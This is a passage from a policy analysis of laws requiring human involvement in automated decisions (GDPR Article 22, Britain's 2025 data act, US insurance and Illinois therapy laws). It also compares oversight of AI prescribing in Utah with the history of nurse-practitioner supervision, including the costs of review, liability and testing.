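The EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machines alone. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* sets out the almost identical version that Britain inherited. The right covers a decision only if it is based "solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan would usually qualify, but recommending a film would not.

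The exceptions allow a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

Regulators don't accept that a decision stops being "solely" automated because an employee clicks "approve". According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, they expect the reviewer to be able to overturn the decision and to know enough to judge the facts behind it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, so a bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an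 employee sign the refusal.

This is stricter than most supervision rules for nurse practitioners, under which a signature was often enough. But somebody has to enforce it, and a rejected borrower usually can't tell whether the clerk spent ten minutes or two seconds on the file.

### Britain's relaxation

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with four new articles. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

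Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications and wants software to reject 9,000 of them. Under the old rule, the employer needed one of the three exceptions or a person who was genuinely involved in the rejections. Under the new one, the software can generally reject applicants by itself. The employer must tell them about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. If 2% of the rejected applicants ask, a person has to look at 180 cases instead of 9,000.

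That saves a lot of work, and it directs the reviewer to people who think something went wrong. It also makes the safeguard depend on the applicant asking for it, and someone who assumes the other candidates were better won't ask, even if the software misread their qualifications. When the change was still a bill, the campaign group Public Law Project objected that it removed the right to meaningful human involvement from every decision that didn't use "special category" data.

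Special category data includes information on health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Decisions that rely even partly on it are still banned, with exceptions, so the old approach survives in much of medicine. One exception applies when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. A patient who asks an AI system to renew a prescription might well give that consent, so this rule alone probably wouldn't stop a British company from copying Utah's pilots.

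The new law improves on the old one in one respect. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the statute itself now excludes a token review. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful. They could rule out quick approvals, or they could accept a fairly superficial check. Decisions checked that superficially would then lose the safeguards, because they would no longer count as solely automated.

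The police and the intelligence services have looser rules. The police can withhold the safeguards from someone if, for example, telling them about a decision would harm an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, and the wording doesn't require anyone to use that opportunity.

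### The EU's proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a second omnibus, on data. The change was meant to make clear that an organisation could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present a lender that relies on the exception risks the objection that automation wasn't necessary, because a clerk could have read the application. Business lobbyists welcomed the change, and privacy groups opposed it.

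Member states have shown little interest in the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that the change appeared to be missing from the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. A later draft restated the right and its exceptions in a recital, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed how the text would simplify the GDPR, and none of the items concerned Article 22. It also argued that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles.

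The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament was still working on its own position that month. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled to the privacy provisions. Once the Parliament has a position, the two institutions have to agree on a final text. Article 22 therefore remains in force as it was, and the Commission's proposed change looks unlikely to succeed, though it could return in the negotiations.

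### Insurance denials in the United States

American states have been adding requirements that a person make certain decisions, most clearly in health insurance. Insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment because they judge it medically unnecessary, and they increasingly use software to help them decide.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Software may still approve treatment. If an insurer gets 1,000 requests and its software would approve 850, clinicians have to decide only the other 150. This keeps the cost of review down and has clinicians decide the cases in which an error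 could save the insurer money.

Several states passed similar laws in 2025, but their wording differs in important ways. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Nebraska only forbids them from making AI the sole basis for one, so a clinician there could rely on it heavily. Maryland's law is close to California's. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

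California already required a clinician to make these denials before SB 1120, which mainly made explicit that the rule applies to AI. The earlier kind of rule could be almost useless in practice. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a simple algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, licensed physicians signed every denial but read almost none of the files. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so it could fail in the same way, although a regulator can check reviews against its list of what the clinician must consider.

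### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on psychotherapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for keeping notes under certain conditions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist would, or produce a treatment plan that they haven't reviewed and approved. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

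Illinois's law requires a person to approve AI treatment plans in advance, and in effect it bans AI from holding therapeutic conversations. Utah, meanwhile, has let an AI system renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Illinois's social workers supported the law out of both concern for patients and professional interest, much as physicians had a professional interest in the disputes over nurse practitioners. The law is easier to apply to an app that advertises itself as a therapist than to a general chatbot that somebody talks to about their depression.

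### Federal threats to the state laws

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws in general. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend enforcement of many of them for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI rules it considered unduly burdensome.

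An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge. The insurance laws have a relatively good chance of surviving because a 1945 federal statute leaves insurance regulation mostly to the states. A federal AI law would not normally override state insurance law unless it dealt specifically with insurance. Illinois can defend its law as an ordinary use of its power to license therapists, but the law applies more directly to AI companies and looks more vulnerable to challenge.

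An older federal law already limits the insurance rules much more than the executive order does. It generally bars states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover most Americans with insurance from work. So SB 1120 doesn't protect Californians whose employers pay claims from their own money.

Federal health programmes still require a person to be involved in denials. Private insurers in Medicare must have a physician or another suitable professional review a denial based on medical necessity. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, but licensed clinicians must make any final decision to refuse. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn more when those clinicians refuse requests the software has flagged.

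### The British call for human control

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The call creates no legal duty. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

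Ten months earlier, Britain had made it easier for software to reject a job applicant without human involvement. The two positions are compatible because Burnham was mainly worried about AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. But they show that a government can support human control of AI in principle while reducing the number of decisions a human has to make.

### AI agents and the direction of change

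Whether these laws cover an AI agent depends mostly on what the agent is doing, and hardly at all on how independently it works.

| Rule | When a person must be involved | AI agents covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to intervene at any time | Those used for a high-risk purpose or in certain products | Unchanged but postponed |
| AI Act, two-person check | Before anyone acts on a match | Those that identify people remotely | Postponed, with exemptions available for police and borders |
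| GDPR, Article 22 | In the decision, or on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Those that make significant decisions about people | In force, with an amendment pending |
| British Articles 22A to 22D | On request, with a stricter rule for sensitive data | The same | Relaxed in February 2026 |
| State insurance laws | Before a denial of care | Those that handle requests for treatment | Spreading |
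| Illinois therapy law | Throughout therapy | Those that offer therapy | In force since August 2025 |

If an agent screens job applicants by searching the web, emailing former employers and scoring the results, Article 22 may apply to the final rejection but not to each email. An agent that reorders stock, or one that deletes the wrong files while writing software, makes no significant decision about a person and usually has no high-risk purpose, so none of these rules requires anyone to approve its actions. The permission prompts that developers switched off in coding tools were a safeguard these laws had never required.

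Article 14 will suit agents better than the other rules do when it takes effect, because a stop button makes sense for a system that keeps acting. Under the recital on oversight, systems should also have, where appropriate, built-in limits that they can't override. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies a certifying body is competent to assess.

None of these jurisdictions has repealed its human-in-the-loop rules outright. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems and may narrow them for some products. Britain has narrowed its rule for ordinary decisions in fields such as hiring and lending, but kept more of it for health. The new laws are in American health insurance and therapy, and mostly cover either refusals of care or work that licensed professionals already do. Doctors and therapists have reason to defend those laws, and insurers can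 still automate their approvals. Rejected job applicants are not organised in the same way, and requiring a person to take part in every rejection costs employers more as applications increase.

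## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Several people who want AI to treat patients expect it to follow nurse practitioners (NPs) out of physician supervision. Greenberg gave the fullest version of this prediction in July 2026, on the website of Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health care companies and could profit if it comes true. Greenberg expects companies to use clinical AI before the law clearly allows it, just as some early NPs practised without clear legal authority, and then to spend years persuading states to allow it. How far the technology spreads would depend on whether Medicare and private insurers pay for it. The Cicero Institute makes much the same argument to legislators in support of its model bill. Some academics also start from the rules for clinicians. Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI systems be licensed like physicians, NPs and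 physician assistants, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

Greenberg calls the analogy imperfect and has promised a second essay on what would happen if the barriers to AI fell much faster than they did for nurse practitioners.

### What the two have in common

Rules requiring physicians to oversee NPs or AI both take up physicians' time, and the places that most need help have the fewest physicians. In its proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published alongside their agreement, Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. It describes the Utah laws that gave NPs, pharmacists and others more power to prescribe as earlier attempts to relieve physicians, and says problems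 remain. The company is in effect offering its software as the next attempt.

The access argument may be even stronger for AI than for NPs. A supervised NP still sees patients all day, and Georgia lets one physician supervise eight NPs. If a physician must approve every AI decision and each approval takes two minutes, the physician can approve 240 in an eight-hour day, with no time for other work. Alon Bergman, who has co-written a licensing proposal, told Penn LDI that AI which merely helps existing clinicians can't make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. Only systems that work with little or no supervision would add enough capacity. Legislators who turn to AI because of a shortage therefore have a reason to drop physician review, and that reason hardly applied to NPs.

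Health workers' unions reject the argument. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by the AFT, which represents nurses as well as teachers, resident physician Michael Massey predicts that fewer doctors will choose primary care if hospitals give routine visits to AI. The history of NPs lends this some support. Their numbers have more than tripled since 2007, yet the share of Americans with a usual source of care has not risen meaningfully for more than a decade.

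In both cases, practice loosened before the law did. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its May 2026 memorandum that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue, with little review of the individual patient. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office concluded that requiring Doctronic to obtain full health records would hold it to a standard that ordinary care often doesn't meet. An NP could have made the same argument about a supervision agreement with a physician who never opened the charts.

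The memorandum also contains the best reply, which is that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them, whereas a chatbot has only the patient's answers and a list of past prescriptions. Doctronic's renewals are mostly for long-term illnesses, for which old test results are most useful.

Utah's staged release resembles the transition periods for new NPs, but Utah asks for better evidence. Most states count an NP's hours. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's general rules for pilots in which AI starts a treatment call for at least 95% agreement with physicians and no cases where the software failed to stop when it should have. However, the agreement rate would also be 100% if physicians approved everything without reading it.

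Professions with an interest in the rule defend it, as they did before. "Physicians have to be in the loop," the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). This time nurses are on the doctors' side. The Montana Nurses Association opposes the Cicero Institute's bill, although NPs in Montana already practise without physician supervision. These positions are compatible, because nurses argued that their training made a supervisor unnecessary, and they don't think software has anything equivalent. They also fear that hospitals could attack safe staffing rules by citing the bill's language against protecting professions' economic interests. AI companies may therefore face opposition from both doctors and nurses, whereas NPs were opposed mostly by doctors.

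### What each review costs

If a physician's time costs $150 an hour and checking an AI's decision takes two minutes, each check costs $5. That is more than the $4 Doctronic was charging patients for an entire prescription renewal in January 2026, a fee it said covered identity checks and retrieving records (Medical Economics, 2026). The company has since made renewals free in Utah, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

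An NP who pays a collaborating physician the median fee of $500 a month spends $6,000 a year. If the NP handles 3,000 visits a year and each earns the clinic $100 (both figures are assumptions), the fee takes $2 of that $100.

| | NP with a paid collaborator | AI renewal, all reviewed | AI renewal, 5% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the service | $100 | $4 | $4 |
| Cost of oversight | $2 | $5 | $0.25 |
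| Oversight as a share of the price | 2% | 125% | About 6% |
| Cost of oversight for each patient if volume doubles | $1 | $5 | $0.25 |

The last row may matter most. A collaboration fee is fixed, so a busy NP hardly notices it, which may be one reason such rules could last for decades. The cost of reviewing every AI decision grows with each new customer. Reviewing a million renewals would take physicians about 33,000 hours and cost $5 million, while reviewing a 5% sample would cost $250,000. A company that wants to grow therefore has much more to gain from ending review than any single NP had from ending supervision.

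The comparison is slightly unfair, because the NP's fee often buys little more than a signature. If a physician spent two minutes on every one of the NP's charts, that would also cost $5 a visit. But $5 is only 5% of a $100 visit. Review is a heavy burden on AI mainly because the rest of the service is so cheap. (The $6,000 fee would pay for 40 hours of a physician's time, enough to read two in five of the NP's charts, if the physician chose to use it that way.)

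The $4 fee is also a start-up's price and could rise. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, and a $5 review would be a bearable 13% of that. If insurers paid $20 for an AI renewal, review would take a quarter of that fee. But competition would probably push the price back down towards the cost of running the software, and any company that still paid for review would be at a disadvantage.

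The risk of lawsuits, however, gives a company a reason to keep review. If review prevented one injury in every 100,000 renewals, and each injury would cost the company $500,000, review would save $5 a renewal, enough to cover its cost. A company that expected review to prevent fewer injuries than that would save money by dropping it. Patients might reasonably want to keep it even then, since many injured people never sue and an award doesn't undo the injury.

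Insurers may be the strongest defenders of review. Greenberg points out that only demand limits how much care an AI can give, which increases the risk of unnecessary treatment. An insurer worried about paying for millions of extra consultations might want to keep requiring a physician's approval simply because it slows care down. It could also pay a flat monthly sum for each patient, which would discourage unnecessary visits without any review.

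### The claim that review makes AI worse

One argument for dropping human review of AI is that the review makes decisions worse. NPs' supporters rarely said this about physician review, though they complained that it was costly or pointless. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and others argue that where AI alone consistently does better than physicians alone, physicians who correct the AI's errors are likely to make its results worse. Khosla has a financial interest in this argument because his firm, Khosla Ventures, invests in AI companies. The firm has published the argument on its website.

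Google's AMIE study partly supports this argument. Physicians' edits worsened the AI's diagnoses more often than they improved them, but the edits did improve its follow-up plans, so the value of physician review depended on the task. Before relying on the argument, a hospital would also have to establish that an AI was consistently better with the hospital's own patients, and someone has to check the AI's work until then.

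The law professor Nicholson Price reaches a more moderate conclusion in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). Price says that a growing body of research shows that physicians are poorly prepared to review AI, and that policy should allow for how much reviewers and their circumstances vary. That could mean dropping review in some places and paying for much better review in others.

### Why a good record for NPs may not carry over

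An NP who treats patients carelessly can lose a career that took years of training. Because an AI system has no career, any deterrent has to work on the company behind it. The Cicero Institute's bill lets the state fine a company or revoke its licence and requires the company to carry insurance, so Massey overstates the problem in thinking that the bill would leave nobody accountable. But a company can weigh a fine against its revenue, and the manager who decided to refer fewer patients to physicians may have left by the time anyone is hurt. A company with one product has a great deal to lose if the state revokes its licence, provided that regulators are willing to cut off all its patients at once.

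One NP's mistakes also affect only one clinic. Suppose an NP who sees 3,000 patients a year misunderstands how two common drugs interact, and this affects one patient in 100, harming up to 30 people a year. If software that handles a million renewals has the same fault, it harms up to 10,000. It would take more than 300 NPs to do that much work, and few of them would share this misunderstanding, though each would have other weaknesses.

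An NP can work only so many hours, which limited how quickly any harm from ending supervision could spread. A state that ended supervision also gained few NPs at first, because training them takes years, so legislators elsewhere had time to see what happened. An AI product could go from a thousand patients to a hundred thousand in a few weeks. By the time a researcher had a year of data, it might have treated more people than all the NPs in a small state.

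That product might also have changed several times by then, and a new model can be better overall but worse at something the old one did well. Morrell and colleagues would have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review a product again only if a change fell outside a plan it had already approved and also gave the product a new use. An update that made the product less accurate at the same task would not lead to another review.

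Even without an update, an AI system's record at one task may be a poor guide to its performance at another. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, Fortune reported. The figure appears to come from a study that compared the AI's treatment plans with clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. When the company's physicians checked the prescription renewals the AI recommended in Utah, they initially agreed with 91%. The two studies measured different things, but anyone relying on the first figure would have expected far fewer disagreements in the second.

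Requiring a company to build a new record after each update need not be expensive. If Utah required 250 reviewed cases in each of nine drug classes, one update would need 2,250 reviews, or $11,250 at $5 each. Four updates a year would cost $45,000. For a company that handles a million renewals a year, this is less than 1% of the cost of reviewing every renewal.

### What is easier to check in software

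Researchers studying NPs often couldn't tell which patients an NP had treated, because practices billed the visits under a physician's name. Doctronic's agreement requires it to log every decision point, so an investigator could search the logs for every patient who reported dizziness and still got a renewal. The same search would be nearly impossible across the paper and electronic charts of a few hundred clinics.

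However, the logs may leave out the most important part. The Cicero Institute's bill would require companies to keep each version of their software so that the state could replay a decision, but it exempts components the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. In many products, that model would have made the decision.

Ending human review of AI needn't end all review, because software can also read the logs. When a state ended NP supervision, nobody took over the physician's job of reading charts. Doctronic, by contrast, proposes to have a second AI system review all patient interactions, and one coding company's automated check has already caught many more dangerous commands than people did. But a second system that runs on the same model as the first, or on one with similar training, may miss the same things.

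AI systems can also be tested more often and more thoroughly than NPs. Before and after every update, a regulator could give a system the same 10,000 fictional patients, including some on rare and dangerous combinations of drugs that an NP might see once in a career. But fictional patients tend to describe their symptoms more clearly than real patients do, so good results might not carry over to real care. Bergman and Bressman both want testing to continue in each hospital after a system passes its exams, and Bergman cites the sepsis program that performed much worse in practice than its seller's reports implied.

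A regulator can also correct every copy of an AI system at once. When Utah removed the heart drug flecainide from the list of drugs Doctronic may renew, the system could no longer renew it for any patient. A nursing board that wanted NPs to stop prescribing a drug would have to change a rule and rely on thousands of people to follow it.

Recall would be hard to carry out at a large service, though. In some pilots, Utah requires physicians to go back to approving every prescription if something goes seriously wrong. A service that handled a million renewals a year would have about 2,740 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 91 hours a day, or 11 or 12 physicians working full shifts. A company that had moved to sampled review would have no reason to keep that many on hand, so it would have to stop the service, and some patients would run out of tablets. The state might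 hesitate to order a recall for that reason. Regulators who want this safeguard to work at scale should ask companies to show where the extra physicians would come from.

### AI equivalents of the safeguards that NPs kept

Many other safeguards on NPs remained after states stopped requiring a supervisor. The table shows what would serve the same purpose for AI and how much of it exists. "Utah" in the last column refers to the state's temporary pilots, whose requirements differ somewhat.

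| Safeguard for NPs | AI equivalent | Likely enforcer | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and national exam | Tests that the developer doesn't write, then a supervised trial | A federal body, or state boards | Supervised trials in Utah, but no national exam |
| State licence | A licence for a company to run a particular system | State agency | Proposed. Utah grants only temporary permission |
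| Limit to a patient population | A list of permitted drugs, conditions and patients | State agency, with limits built into the software | Yes, in Utah |
| Duty to refer | Fixed triggers that pass a case to a physician | State agency, through tests and audits | Yes, in Utah |
| Drug Enforcement Administration registration | None while controlled drugs are off limits | State agency | Utah excludes these drugs |
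| Liability insurance | Malpractice cover that names the AI | State agency and insurers | Yes, in Utah, though a company may insure itself |
| Hospital privileges | A hospital's own tests and approval | Hospital | Left mostly to each hospital |
| National Practitioner Data Bank | A national register of incidents and penalties | Federal government | No. Utah collects its own reports |
| Renewal of certification | New tests after each significant update | Licensing body or the FDA | No general rule for clinical AI |
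| Medicare's collaboration rule | Payment only for AI that meets set conditions | Medicare | Proposed |

Utah has dealt best with limits on use. Its May memorandum proposed that patients on certain anti-clotting drugs get only a 30-day supply at first, see a physician after about 90 days, and then have a physician review their treatment twice a year. This keeps physicians involved with the patients most likely to be harmed, and it takes far less of their time than approving every renewal of a vitamin.

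Insurance is worth little if patients can't claim on it. Doctronic's terms of service said that it could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the limit for AI renewals. Nobody has a long record of claims against AI prescribers, so insurers can't yet tell careful companies from careless ones when they set prices. Making that distinction was one of the useful things insurance did in the case of NPs.

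The most obvious gap is the lack of a register of sanctioned AI companies. A hospital can look up whether an NP has been sanctioned in another state, but it may never hear that an AI company has lost its permission to operate there. Greenberg asks whether the National Practitioner Data Bank might expand to include AI care companies. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models and the steps taken to correct them. That would improve on the Data Bank, where patients can't look up entries on NPs. It would work only if companies had to report errors, because a patient who took the wrong dose for a year may never know that software chose it.

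Re-examination matters more for AI than for NPs, but it is still mostly a proposal. Bressman and colleagues suggest rerunning updated tests every year. An annual test is a sensible minimum, but a system that changes every three months could run for most of the year in versions that nobody outside the company has tested. Testing after each significant update would be better, though someone would have to define "significant", and companies would prefer a narrow definition.

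It isn't settled who would do this work. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call licensing a "clever thought experiment" but question how boards would acquire the expertise and who would be liable for mistakes. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for riskier work and shift liability to developers as a system gained autonomy. That seems fair, and it would give developers a reason to hesitate before seeking independence for their systems. Bergman wants a new federal office to certify competence and the states to regulate how clinicians supervise AI. The Cicero Institute would leave most of it to the states.

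### Evidence that would show the comparison misleads

If the comparison holds, physicians' review of AI drafts will become nominal when nobody pays properly for it. Hospitals could test this by planting errors in the drafts over several months of ordinary work. If physicians kept catching most of the errors, even after thousands of correct drafts, the history of physicians leaving nurse practitioners' charts unread would be a poor guide to the oversight of AI.

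The comparison also predicts that the cost of review will gradually weaken the rules. If Utah's companies met every target and the state still required a physician to approve each renewal three years later, with no powerful profession insisting on it, then the calculation based on $5 reviews would have overstated the pressure to loosen the rules. It would also have overstated that pressure if insurers came to pay for review as a normal part of the service.

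In a good trial, researchers could randomly assign prescription renewals to AI alone, to a physician alone, or to AI with a physician's approval. If AI alone clearly did best, states would have a reason to drop physician review that has little to do with shortages or cost, and the NP precedent would add nothing to it. If AI with a physician did much better than AI alone, dropping review would make care measurably worse, an effect researchers never clearly found when states stopped requiring physicians to supervise NPs. The trial would need a great many patients to detect differences in rare injuries.

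The strongest reason not to use NPs as a model for AI is that harm could spread quickly through many copies of an AI system. The reassuring studies of NPs looked for gradual changes in statewide averages. Even if they describe NPs well, they would not help us estimate the risk of one update leading to hundreds of similar injuries in a week.

Finally, Greenberg's political prediction could be wrong about timing. After about fifty years, NPs still lack full practice authority in many states. But at least one bill in Congress would license AI to prescribe drugs, according to Penn LDI. If Congress passed such a bill and overrode the states, AI companies would skip the long series of state campaigns that the prediction depends on. A single notorious death could produce an equally quick national rule restricting AI, as happened with Britain's physician associates.
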